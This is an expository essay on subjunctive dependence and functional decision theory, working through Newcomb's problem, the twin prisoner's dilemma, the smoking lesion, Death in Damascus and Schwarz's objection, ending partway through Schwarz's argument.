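# Subjunctive dependence: how a decision is linked to other instances of its algorithm

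## Why a predictor seems different from a lesion

Subjunctive dependence is a relation from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Something subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different had the function's output been different, whether or not one causes the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced the term and based a theory of choice on it, called functional decision theory (FDT). According to FDT, an agent should think of herself as computing a decision function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. She should choose the output that would have the best results if everything that computes the function returned it.

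The puzzle behind all this is much older than the theory, and it comes from three thought experiments.

### The three cases

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast beforehand, has put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. The predictor's past forecasts were right 99% of the time. The contents of the boxes can no longer change. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

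The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem with a second player. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

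The smoking lesion problem, which goes back to Brian Skyrms in 1980, is set in a world where smoking is harmless. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smokers therefore die of lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, even though smoking doesn't cause it. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, where dollars measure how much she values an outcome.

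### News and effects

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news if she learned she had chosen it. To evaluate an act, an EDT agent supposes she has learned that she performed it and updates her other beliefs to fit.

In Newcomb's problem, if an evidential decision theorist learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% sure that box B was full, so she values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would think there was a 1% chance that the box was full, so she values two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin, because her cooperating would be evidence that the twin had cooperated too. And she doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

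Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent also imagines each act in turn, but she imagines it as an intervention, setting one variable in her model of the world and updating only what lies causally downstream of it. For example, someone who reads a low barometer should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger gives no reason to expect one, because the needle does not cause the weather. Judea Pearl formalized interventions with the do-operator, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to state CDT.

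In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act does not affect the contents of box B, so whatever probability *p* she gives to a full box stays at *p* when she intervenes on her act. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she two-boxes. She defects against her twin because nothing she does affects the twin's choice, and defecting pays an extra $1,000 either way. She also smokes, because smoking cannot give her the lesion.

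Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the twin case is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent can take or leave a thousand, and whether she gets a million is causally independent of what she does. One way to predict whether she will take the thousand is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and observe what it does. Her twin is such a replica, even if nobody observes the twin's choice.

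Lewis also worked out how accurate the forecast must be for the two theories to disagree. If the forecast is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, EDT favours leaving the thousand when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which happens when *q* is above 0.5005. A predictor slightly more accurate than a coin toss is therefore enough for them to disagree.

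### Wanting to one-box and to smoke

Many people who hear these cases want to take one box and also want to smoke. An agent who did both would, on average, win more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT agents in the lesion problem, but neither theory recommends both. Gibbard and Harper (1981) were early defenders of the causal theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they held that a rational agent must, to be consistent, either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain.

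The case for this is that the stories match closely. In each, a background process that the agent's act does not affect determines whether she gets the large prize, and she then takes or leaves a small sure one. The table of probabilities for Newcomb's problem becomes a table for the lesion problem if we replace "is disposed to two-box" with "has the lesion", "the predictor forecasts two-boxing" with "gets cancer", "box B is empty" with "dies", and "takes both boxes" with "smokes". An EDT agent needs no other change to her model, and a CDT agent can reuse her causal diagram as well.

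The strength of the correlation also does not distinguish the predictor from the lesion. *Counterfactuals*, a forum post on the comparison, makes both correlations perfect: everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, nobody without it smokes or gets cancer, and the predictor never errs. Everyone who smokes or two-boxes then gets a small gain and a big loss.

So a theory that uses only the probabilities has to treat the two problems alike, as does one that also uses the causes. Ellery Eells and others proposed versions of EDT that recommend smoking (roughly, because the agent has already noticed her craving, so smoking would tell her nothing further), but those versions also recommend two-boxing. Anyone who wants to both one-box and smoke has to identify a difference between the two problems that appears in neither the probability table nor the causal diagram.

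The usual solution is to give up on one-boxing, on the grounds that it is silly in the same way that refraining from smoking plainly is. One-boxers can taunt two-boxers that one-boxers are rich and two-boxers are not. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational and it was already unavailable when they chose.

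Lewis, a committed two-boxer, did not think this should convince one-boxers. He didn't think they even had to grant that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality on anyone's conception of it, including their own. Suppose a predictor announces that she will reward whichever choice EDT condemns. The announcement makes that choice excellent news, so EDT no longer condemns it, and the scenario is contradictory. Lewis called the result a standoff.

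Two-boxing can be defended without its most familiar premise, the dominance principle, which says to take the option that pays more whatever the background facts are. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to the principle but defend two-boxing on other grounds, so refuting one argument for two-boxing does not settle the matter.

### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) instead attacks the analogy itself, using a version of the lesion problem in which the harmless pleasure is chewing gum. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the test with cigarettes.

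A CDT agent would respond differently to two binding contracts. The one-boxing contract commits her to taking only box B, and takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. The no-smoking contract commits her to not smoking, and takes effect before any cancer has spread. She would gladly sign the one-boxing contract. If the predictor forecasts bound agents as well as free ones, signing raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. She would turn down the no-smoking contract even if it were free, because she would lose a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2004 paper by the philosopher Simon Burgess for this pair of responses.

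Even CDT treats the two problems differently if the agent chooses early enough. The parallel that Gibbard and Harper relied on holds only for a choice made after the background fact is in place. If the choice is moved back a week, the diagram for Newcomb's problem gains an arrow from the contract to the forecast. The lesion diagram gains no such arrow, because no contract the agent could sign would affect the lesion. A predictor therefore does differ from a lesion, and the difference matters to what an agent should do at some point in the story.

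A causal theorist can accept the whole test and still say the agent should two-box once she faces the boxes. The new arrow is an ordinary causal one, and it starts from a contract that nobody offers in Nozick's version of the problem. Getting from "she should have signed" to "she should one-box now" requires a further premise, that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this premise as a common background assumption there.

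A causal theorist can deny it. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, holds that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it, and compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a rich eccentric pays a fortune to anyone who at midnight sincerely intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. The money is paid before the toxin is due to be drunk, so there is every reason to form the intention but, once the money is in the bank, there seems to be no reason to drink. Weber (2016) lists Burgess's 2004 paper among the defences of two-boxing that separate the stages of the problem in time.

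Yudkowsky and Soares think this position has a serious drawback. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one were bound, without paying for the contract. They add that a CDT agent who could rewrite her own way of deciding would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind, and they are reluctant to call a procedure rational when it recommends its own replacement. Burgess accepts the inconsistency over time, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce, another leading causal theorist, does too. Their position seems stable. The objection has force only for someone who already thinks that the right theory of choice must recommend itself. A two-boxer can answer that a predictor who pays people for being a certain sort of person gives them a reason to become that sort of person, but that this doesn't settle what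 they should do with the boxes afterwards.

The test still helps locate the difference, because it can be applied to cases in between. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, another forum post, describes a case with the same boxes and money, but whoever fills box B checks the agent's genes and leaves the box empty if she has a gene associated with two-boxing. A contract to one-box, however early she signs it, does not change her genes, so a CDT agent would not pay for it. By this test, the case belongs with the lesion, despite its resemblance to Newcomb's problem. The post presumes that most LessWrong readers would one-box anyway. If that is right, the urge to one-box depends at least as much on the boxes and the money as on the predictor, and it would be unwise to rest a theory on that urge alone.

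Newcomb's predictor has some grasp of the agent's reasoning, which the gene-reader lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the difference between a predictor and a lesion, since the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and works out what she will do, and a lesion does not. Someone can care about how the predictor works and still accept CDT. *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) argues that asking how the predictor makes her forecast yields a more complete argument than the standard ones, and that this argument supports a form of causal decision theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a reason to one-box that still holds after the forecast is made, when the choice can no longer causally affect it, and for that they need a relation that is not causal.

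In the third section of their paper, they write that FDT starts from the intuition that a predictor's forecast in some sense depends on what the agent will do, while a lesion does not. They call this dependence subjunctive, after the grammatical mood of "if she were to take both boxes". The term distinguishes it from causal dependence, which would have to run backwards in time here, and from purely statistical dependence, which also links the lesion to the agent's choice.

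## The definition: systems that compute the same function

When "two physical systems are computing the same function", Yudkowsky and Soares say that "their behaviors 'subjunctively depend' upon that function". "Function" has its mathematical sense here, a rule that assigns one output to each input. Addition is one example, and an agent's decision function is another. Any physical system that computes a function is an instance of it, whether the system is a person, a copy of her or a model of her in someone else's head.

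Under this definition, each system depends on the function, and the two match because the function is the same. Neither depends directly on the other. If an agent has nine copies, there are ten links to the function rather than forty-five links between pairs, and none of the ten instances controls the others. When an agent and her twin both cooperate, neither one's action causes the other's.

Yudkowsky and Soares take no side on whether there is really a function for a person's behaviour to depend on. In a footnote, they say they are agnostic about what computations and other logical objects ultimately are. They posit a logical object only to keep the exposition simple, and note that one could instead say the decision-makers depend on each other. Someone who regards functions as useful fictions can therefore still use the definition, provided she is willing to reason about what would happen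 if a function had a different output.

### Two calculators

The main example in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 as well, though no signal passes between them. She can't be certain, because she may have misread the display, or a cosmic ray may have changed the output. But insofar as both machines work, they must give the same answer, because they are computing the same sum. Levinstein and Soares treat all implementations of one function this way, as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

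The calculators would both compute addition even if one added column by column and the other looked up the answer in a stored table. Computing the same function is therefore a weaker condition than running the same algorithm, if an algorithm is a particular way of getting from input to output. Writers on FDT often use "function" and "algorithm" interchangeably. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, represents an agent's decision algorithm as a mathematical function, but adds in a note that some purposes may require a finer notion, under which different algorithms can produce the same output for every input.

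Instances of a function are guaranteed to give matching outputs only when they have the same input. If the second calculator is adding 6288 and 1049, it still computes addition, but it will show 7337. An observer who knows some arithmetic can work out one display from the other, but the two displays no longer have to match.

### The twin and the predictor

Decisions have the same parts as sums:

| | Two calculators | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem |
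|---|---|---|---|
| Function | addition | the decision function the twins share | the agent's decision function |
| Input | 6288 and 1048 | what each twin knows and wants when she chooses | what the agent will know and want when she faces the boxes |
| Machines | the calculators | the two people | the agent and the predictor's model of her |
| Output | 7336 | cooperate or defect | one box or both |

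In the version of the twin case that Levinstein and Soares use, the twins have the same knowledge and rank the outcomes the same way, from "I defect and she cooperates" at the top to "I cooperate and she defects" at the bottom. Each twin wants the money for herself, but the inputs are identical when described from the chooser's own point of view. An FDT agent can therefore ask what their shared reasoning should conclude, since both of them will act on that conclusion. She never considers the outcomes in which only one of them defects, because those would require the same function to return two different outputs for the same input.

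The predictor in Newcomb's problem fits this definition less exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that she is not literally implementing the agent's decision function. But she has an accurate representation of it, so the agent in effect has a "twin" inside her mind. This twin corresponds to the second calculator. The predictor gives it the situation the agent will later face, sees which option it selects, and fills box B or leaves it empty accordingly. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the twin always selects what the agent will select. If either condition fails, the match is weaker but does not disappear.

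The predictor runs her model before the agent chooses, but the timing doesn't affect the comparison. Two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 show the same number even if one does so a day before the other. Likewise, an FDT agent treats her decision function as having the same output on the same input, whether the predictor's model computes it or she does.

### Type and token

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the difference between CDT and FDT using the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. Peirce pointed out that English contains only one word "the", while a printed page contains many (Wetzel 1998, *Type/token distinction*). The abstract word is the type, and each printed instance is a token of it.

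A CDT agent considers changing a token. She imagines this particular act going differently, as if she were correcting one printed "the" and leaving the others alone. An FDT agent considers changing the type, as if she were changing how the word is spelled, so that every occurrence changes. The type has to be the function's output on a given input rather than the bodily movement, because a predictor who models the agent taking one box does not take a box herself. The agent's decision and the result inside the predictor's model are both tokens of that output.

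*Cheating Death in Damascus* expresses this in the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A note in the paper clarifies that FDT, like CDT and EDT, prescribes an act rather than a new algorithm. The agent evaluates each act by supposing that her existing algorithm returned it.

### A graph with a node for the function

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a procedure by drawing the agent's model of Newcomb's problem as a graph. The top node represents the output of her decision function on her present input. Arrows run from it to her act and to the predictor's forecast. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the contents of box B, and her act and the contents determine how much money she gets.

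The top node stands for a mathematical fact. An FDT agent's model has variables for such facts as well as for physical ones. It might include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. The label on the node for her own decision function refers to the model that contains the node. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless. She can have a variable for the output before she knows its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate representation of itself.

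A CDT agent's graph has almost the same shape, but with his predisposition in place of the function's output. The predisposition is a fact about him that explains both his act and the forecast. He intervenes on the act, which cuts its link to the predisposition and leaves the forecast unchanged. The FDT agent intervenes on the function's output, so the change affects both the act and the forecast.

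Levinstein and Soares write the value of an act *a* for an FDT agent as

U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

with the sum taken over the possible states of the world *s*. P is her probability function, G is her graph, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how much she values doing *a* in state *s*. The expression FDT(P, G) names the top node. The matching formula for CDT has do(Act = *a*) instead, and is otherwise the same.

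In Newcomb's problem the state is whether box B is full. Suppose the agent sets the top node to one-boxing. Her act becomes one-boxing, the forecast becomes one-boxing with probability 0.99, and so the box is full with probability 0.99. The value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If she sets the node to two-boxing instead, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

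The FDT agent takes one box. An EDT agent reaches the same two figures by updating on her own act. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing figure, a misprint for $990,000.) The two theories recommend different acts in the smoking lesion problem. There, the FDT agent's graph has an arrow from the function's output to smoking but none to cancer, so setting the output to "smoke" does not change her probability of cancer.

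The twin case has a simpler graph, with one node and an arrow from it to each twin's act. Setting the node to "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" is worth $1,000.

The FDT agent leaves the extra thousand behind even though, once she has worked all this out, she is almost certain that she is a one-boxer and hence about 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for her to take both boxes, her decision function would have to return two-boxing on this input, and the box would then probably be empty. They compare changing the act while holding the forecast fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when it adds 6288 and 1048, while the sum is still 7336.

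The comparison is less decisive than they suggest. We can easily imagine a calculator showing the wrong number, and a causal theorist can just as coherently imagine her act alone departing from what her decision function returns. At most, the comparison supports the claim that CDT's suppositions are the wrong ones to use while she is still deciding what her function will return, not the claim that they are incoherent.

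The procedure also requires a graph, but the formula gives no method for working out where the arrows go. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

### Copies in lock-step

Levinstein and Soares also state the theory without a graph, using a notion that causal decision theorists already had. A dependency hypothesis is a complete answer to the question of what state the world would be in for each thing the agent might do. She usually doesn't know which dependency hypothesis is true, so she spreads her confidence over several. In CDT, each hypothesis is a list of claims of the form "if I were to do *a*, state *s* would hold". FDT replaces these with claims of the form "if my algorithm on this input returned *a*, state *s* would hold". In symbols, with an arrow for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", each claim is

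MyAlgorithm(input) = *a* □→ *s*,

and a full hypothesis contains one such claim for every available act. The input is a list that includes the agent's probabilities, her utilities and what she has observed.

Newcomb's problem has four dependency hypotheses: box B is full whichever option the agent takes, empty whichever she takes, full only if she one-boxes, or full only if she two-boxes. A CDT agent splits all her confidence between the first two, because her act has no effect on the box. If the predictor has an independent 99% chance of being accurate, as in the 2017 model, an FDT agent assigns 0.99 to "full only if my algorithm returns one-boxing" and 0.01 to "full only if it returns two-boxing". The second would be true if the predictor were going to be wrong whichever option she took. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities again gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.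 CDT and FDT agents can therefore agree about the boxes, the money and the predictor's record, and disagree only about which conditionals should guide the choice.

The FDT agent's conditionals come out this way because of a requirement that Levinstein and Soares call "subjunctive lock-step". If one instance of a function were to return *a* on some input, every other instance would return *a* on that input too. This requirement is enough to settle the twin case, and Levinstein and Soares think any acceptable theory of these conditionals must meet it. They do not offer a theory of the conditionals themselves, whose suppositions are mathematically impossible whenever the function in fact returns something else.

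### Death's appointment book

Levinstein and Soares want subjunctive dependence to cover more than copies that act in lock-step, as their treatment of a case called Death in Damascus shows. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000, and she will survive only if she and Death are in different cities. Death chose his city yesterday by perfectly predicting hers, and he can no longer change it.

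CDT is unstable here. The more confident the agent is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks to her. If she is 90% sure she will stay, she is 90% sure Death will be in Damascus, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But if that persuades her to flee, she has reason to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. In an FDT agent's graph, the output of her decision function determines both her own location and Death's. She dies in Damascus if it returns staying, and in Aleppo, a dollar poorer, if it returns fleeing, so she stays.

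Death might predict where she will be by running a copy of her decision procedure in his head. But Levinstein and Soares point out that nothing in the story requires this. He may just look her up in an appointment book that lists where she will be, without understanding how she thinks. In that case, neither Death nor the book computes her decision function, or anything like it.

Levinstein and Soares hold that Death's location still depends on her decision function. If she thinks the book is a reliable guide to where she will be, in her view the entry depends on how her decision procedure behaves. The entry is "Damascus" because the procedure outputs "stay".

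Yudkowsky and Soares also gave Death a book in their 2017 version, but they specified where its entries come from. Death bases them on an accurate prediction of the agent's decision procedure, made from detailed observations of an earlier state of the world. So even if the book computes nothing, something that modelled the agent helped to produce it. In the 2020 version, the book only has to be reliable, and its origin is left open.

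In a variant due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free, and the agent can also pay $1 to let a truly random coin toss decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so if she buys it, the book lists only that she will randomize. Both theories value buying at $499, which is half of $1,000, minus the $1 price. CDT always values the better of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, so a CDT agent keeps her dollar and dies. On the FDT graph, staying and fleeing are both worth nothing, because Death will be waiting in whichever city she chooses, so an FDT agent buys the coin. The entry in the book depends on the output of her decision function, here "randomize", and not on which city she ends up in.

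### A narrow and a broad reading

These examples leave two readings of subjunctive dependence. On the narrow reading, it holds only between systems that compute the same function. The 2017 definition literally describes this, and other writers have read it that way. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019), for example, paraphrases the definition as two decision processes involving the same calculation. On the broad reading, something subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different had the function's output been different, even if it computes nothing itself.

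The narrow reading, taken strictly, fails even for Newcomb's problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she should change only what subjunctively depends on her decision function's output, and she should change all of it. Box B does not compute her decision function. If she changed only instances of the function, she would treat the contents of box B as fixed and have no reason to leave the thousand dollars.

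The simplest repair is to include whatever the instances go on to cause. The predictor's model computes the function, and the result leads the predictor to fill the box, so the contents depend on the function's output. The repair also covers Death's book in the 2017 version, where the entries derive from an accurate model of the agent, but not a book that is merely reliable. Someone who holds the repaired narrow reading has to ask who wrote the book and how, and if nobody modelled the agent, has to deny that the entry depends on the agent.

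The broad reading gives Levinstein and Soares the result they want here, and it fits how Yudkowsky and Soares use the term outside their definition. In one of their examples, a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays. She does no arithmetic, yet they count what she writes as subjunctively dependent on the calculator's output, because she would have written something different if the calculator had shown something different.

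Levinstein and Soares extend the relation further in discussing a case from Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. On the interpretation they find most natural, being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways, and her decision function determines how she would act. Whether she is a psychopath therefore depends on what the function returns, even though she was born one way or the other. She refrains because if she pressed the button, she would be a psychopath. Here a fact about her character, rather than the output of a second machine, changes along with her function's output, because that fact partly consists in what the output would be. They allow that one could instead model psychopathy as acting on her behaviour without going through her decision function, in which case the dependence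 disappears.

This flexibility makes the broad reading harder to apply. Under the narrow reading, someone could in principle test for dependence by looking for a system that computes the function. The broad reading provides only the conditional that the thing would be different if the output were different, so applying it depends on how one evaluates that conditional. Levinstein and Soares sometimes write as though a prediction's reliability were enough to establish dependence. They say that a reliable prediction by Death will depend on the agent's algorithm "regardless of the means he employs".

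Levinstein and Soares's example of a predictor who goes by eye colour shows that a forecast can be reliable without depending on the agent's algorithm. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor forecasts from eye colour alone. Her forecasts about blue-eyed people are then right 99% of the time. Yet Levinstein and Soares conclude that a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows the predictor's method should take both boxes, since the forecast doesn't depend on what the agent's algorithm returns. If the agent took one box, the predictor would be wrong about her.

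Reliability cannot establish the dependence even if we exclude this predictor by requiring that a reliable one would also have been right if the agent had chosen otherwise. That requirement already assumes that a reliable predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. Levinstein and Soares accept in a note that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm. They add that the agent can infer some of these dependences from her own conditional probabilities.

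## How it differs from causal influence

The simplest alternative to subjunctive dependence is to explain its examples by common causes. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, and nobody posits a special relation between the barometer and the storm. Similarly, two calculators agree because their designers learned the same arithmetic. Twins reason alike because they share genes and an upbringing. The forecast in Newcomb's problem matches the choice because both result from the state of the agent's brain when the predictor examined it.

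If a common cause fully explains the correlation, a CDT agent has no reason to change her mind, since her choice can't affect that cause.

### Calculators on opposite sides of the universe

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any two calculators on Earth probably have many causes in common. But if someone found two calculators performing the same calculation on different sides of the universe, she might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. Two species might also arrive independently at the same decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think laws of nature or mathematical structures could explain this convergence, and that the explanation need not be causal.

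The calculator example removes the shared designer but leaves many causes that the two calculators don't have in common. Each calculator has a physical history that ends with 7336 on its display, and the two histories together account for both displays. Similar pressures could also explain why both species built adding machines. Creatures who trade or keep herds need correct totals, so similar devices could appear in two places, much as eyes evolved more than once.

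The two histories don't explain why the displays had to match. The mathematical explanation is that both machines add 6288 and 1048, which have only one sum. A sceptic can reply that this only redescribes the agreement, because calling both machines adders already implies that they display the right total.

That is partly right, since nobody would call a machine an adder if it usually gave wrong totals. But the mathematical answer also implies that a third adder, built by someone else from water pipes, would show 7336, and we couldn't learn that from either history. The example of the distant calculators doesn't settle whether the mathematical answer is an explanation or just a compact description. That depends on whether one accepts explanations that cite no causes, as some philosophers do, modeling them as one fact holding in virtue of another.

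Yudkowsky gives a better argument, which works even for calculators from the same factory, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post about the theory that preceded FDT. It relies on a rule for causal graphs. If an observer knows everything that causes two events, and has seen none of their joint effects, learning about one event should tell her nothing more about the other. Suppose someone writes the same number on two slips of paper and sends one to Mars and one to Venus. An observer who doesn't know the number can learn the number on the Venus slip by reading the Mars slip. If she watched him write the number, reading one slip tells her nothing new about the other.

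The rule fails for two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. The observer knows the exact physical state of both machines at the start but hasn't done the multiplication. The rule implies that the displays are independent for her, but if she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus calculator does too. Suppose she has narrowed the product down to two candidates and thinks them equally likely. If the displays were independent, she should assign a 25% probability to Mars showing the first candidate and Venus the second. Her probability should be far below 25%, because both machines are computing the same product.

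Yudkowsky concludes that the observer's graph needs another node above both displays, standing for the unknown product. This node behaves like a cause when she reasons about it. If the calculators have small random faults, and two show 56,088 while a third shows 56,086, she will treat each display as evidence about the true product. If those are the only two candidates, equally likely at first, and each calculator is right 99% of the time, she should end up 99% sure of 56,088.

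The common-cause reading can't account for this node, because the observer already knows all the physical causes. But she needs the node only because she can't multiply instantly. Someone who knew the initial states and could work out all their consequences would already know both displays, so she would learn nothing about one from the other. The argument therefore shows that a purely causal graph is inadequate for a reasoner with logical uncertainty, but not that the product exerts some extra influence on the machines.

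An agent facing a choice may know her own beliefs, desires and history in detail without yet knowing what they will lead her to do. Yudkowsky tells her to take the initial state of her computation as given and vary only its output. He suggests that her upbringing determines who makes the decision, but that what she decides is still up to her. The output is therefore distinct from the common cause. The common cause determines which function she computes, and the node stands for what that function returns. A causal theorist can object that, if she is deterministic, her initial state also determines the output, so varying the output means supposing something impossible. FDT allows her to suppose it anyway.

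### The scribe in Paris

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. In their example, what the scribe in Paris writes depends on the calculator's display both causally and subjunctively. Since she copies the number rather than computing the sum, the claim holds only on the broad reading of subjunctive dependence.

Even the broad reading needs to be extended slightly if causal dependence is to be a special case of subjunctive dependence. The definition concerns dependence on a function, but what the scribe writes depends on a physical display. If a cosmic ray made the Paris calculator show 7337, she would write 7337, although the sum would still be 7336 and a working calculator elsewhere would still show 7336. What she writes therefore tracks the sum only while the calculator works. To include her case, subjunctive dependence must be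 able to hold between two events, as well as between an event and a function.

One thing then depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different, and the dependence is causal when a causal chain makes this true. Causation can also occur without such dependence. Suppose an assistant is ready to read the scribe the correct total if the display fails. The display still causes her to write 7336, but she would have written 7336 without it.

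The broad reading also resembles David Lewis's well-known analysis of causation, on which one event causally depends on another, separate event if it would not have happened without it. If the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen differently, her choice may count as a cause of the earlier forecast on this analysis. Lewis avoids this result by ruling out the reading of "would have been different" on which the past varies with the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares can't do that, because they need the forecast to vary. They can reply that the forecast depends on a function's output, which is not an event.

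If causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, FDT always takes the ordinary effects of an act into account. An FDT agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill takes the $100 bill, as a CDT agent would. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two theories agree whenever an agent's act is correlated only with the things it causes. They can disagree when something depends on the agent's decision function other than through her act.

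### What lies before and after a choice

In Newcomb's problem, subjunctive dependence links the agent's decision to a forecast made in her past. Causal arrows run from earlier events to later ones, but a function's output on a given input has no date, so arrows from it can lead to events at any time. The forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* calls the agent's present act and the predictor's past act "logical-causal descendants" of one computation. There is no arrow from the act back to the forecast, so the theory involves no backward causation. The agent also can't change the past, because nothing she decides will fill box B if it is empty.

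Soares denies that he can control the past. He distinguishes between himself, with all his memories and moods, and the decision procedure he follows, which is much smaller and which other systems may also run. On his view, the procedure controls what comes after each of its instances. Suppose a predictor runs it on Monday, fills box B on Tuesday and shows Soares the boxes on Wednesday. The predictor filled the box before Soares saw it, but after Monday's instance ran. Nothing that happened before the earliest instance depends on the procedure in this way.

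The distinction between the procedure and the person matters because a predictor may be able to model only the procedure. Soares imagines a predictor who can tell whether he will one-box but not what he would draw on a whiteboard. The drawing would depend on his recent thoughts and perhaps on the wind on his face, and nobody has simulated all of that in advance. Whether he one-boxes depends on a short calculation that the predictor can also do.

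If Soares controls what his procedure returns, it is hard to deny that he has some control over the contents of the box. If he doesn't, it is hard to see why the benefits of a particular output should give him a reason to leave the thousand dollars. Soares replies that the procedure controls him, and that he can't make it two-box because he can't make two-boxing the more profitable output.

He grants that someone still torn between theories puts much more of herself into the decision, so that in her case the person and the procedure are nearly the same. Her case matters more for a theory meant to guide choice, because she is the one who needs the advice. She arguably has a kind of control over the forecast, but only in the sense that it would be different if her reasoning came out differently.

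Ignoring time order has stranger results when the agent can see the money. In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Under CDT and EDT, she should take everything, but under FDT she should leave the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving it on the grounds that 99 out of 100 agents inclined to take both would have found box B empty.

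### Schwarz's ordinary box

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects what this implies about the box. He refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and later published parts of his report. His objection starts from the way Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an act *a*, which is the same for all three theories:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and *x* is what the agent has observed. P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of *o* in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a*. In EDT, this is the ordinary conditional probability of *o* given *x* and *a*. In CDT and FDT, it is a counterfactual probability, but the two theories use different counterfactuals.

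On this reading, an act's value in both CDT and FDT depends on what would happen if the agent performed it, and the theories differ only on what would happen. Schwarz points out that many causal theorists, including Gibbard, Harper and Joyce, define expected utility this way. FDT would then be a version of their theory rather than an alternative to it, although "causal" would be a poor name for theories of this kind.

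He then asks what would in fact happen, using a case in which the agent can see that box B is empty. His argument has four steps:

1. Box B is an ordinary box, and it is empty.
2. Nothing the agent can do now has any effect on what is in it.
3. The predictor can be wrong, and has been wrong before.
4. So if the agent were to take only box B, she would get an empty box.

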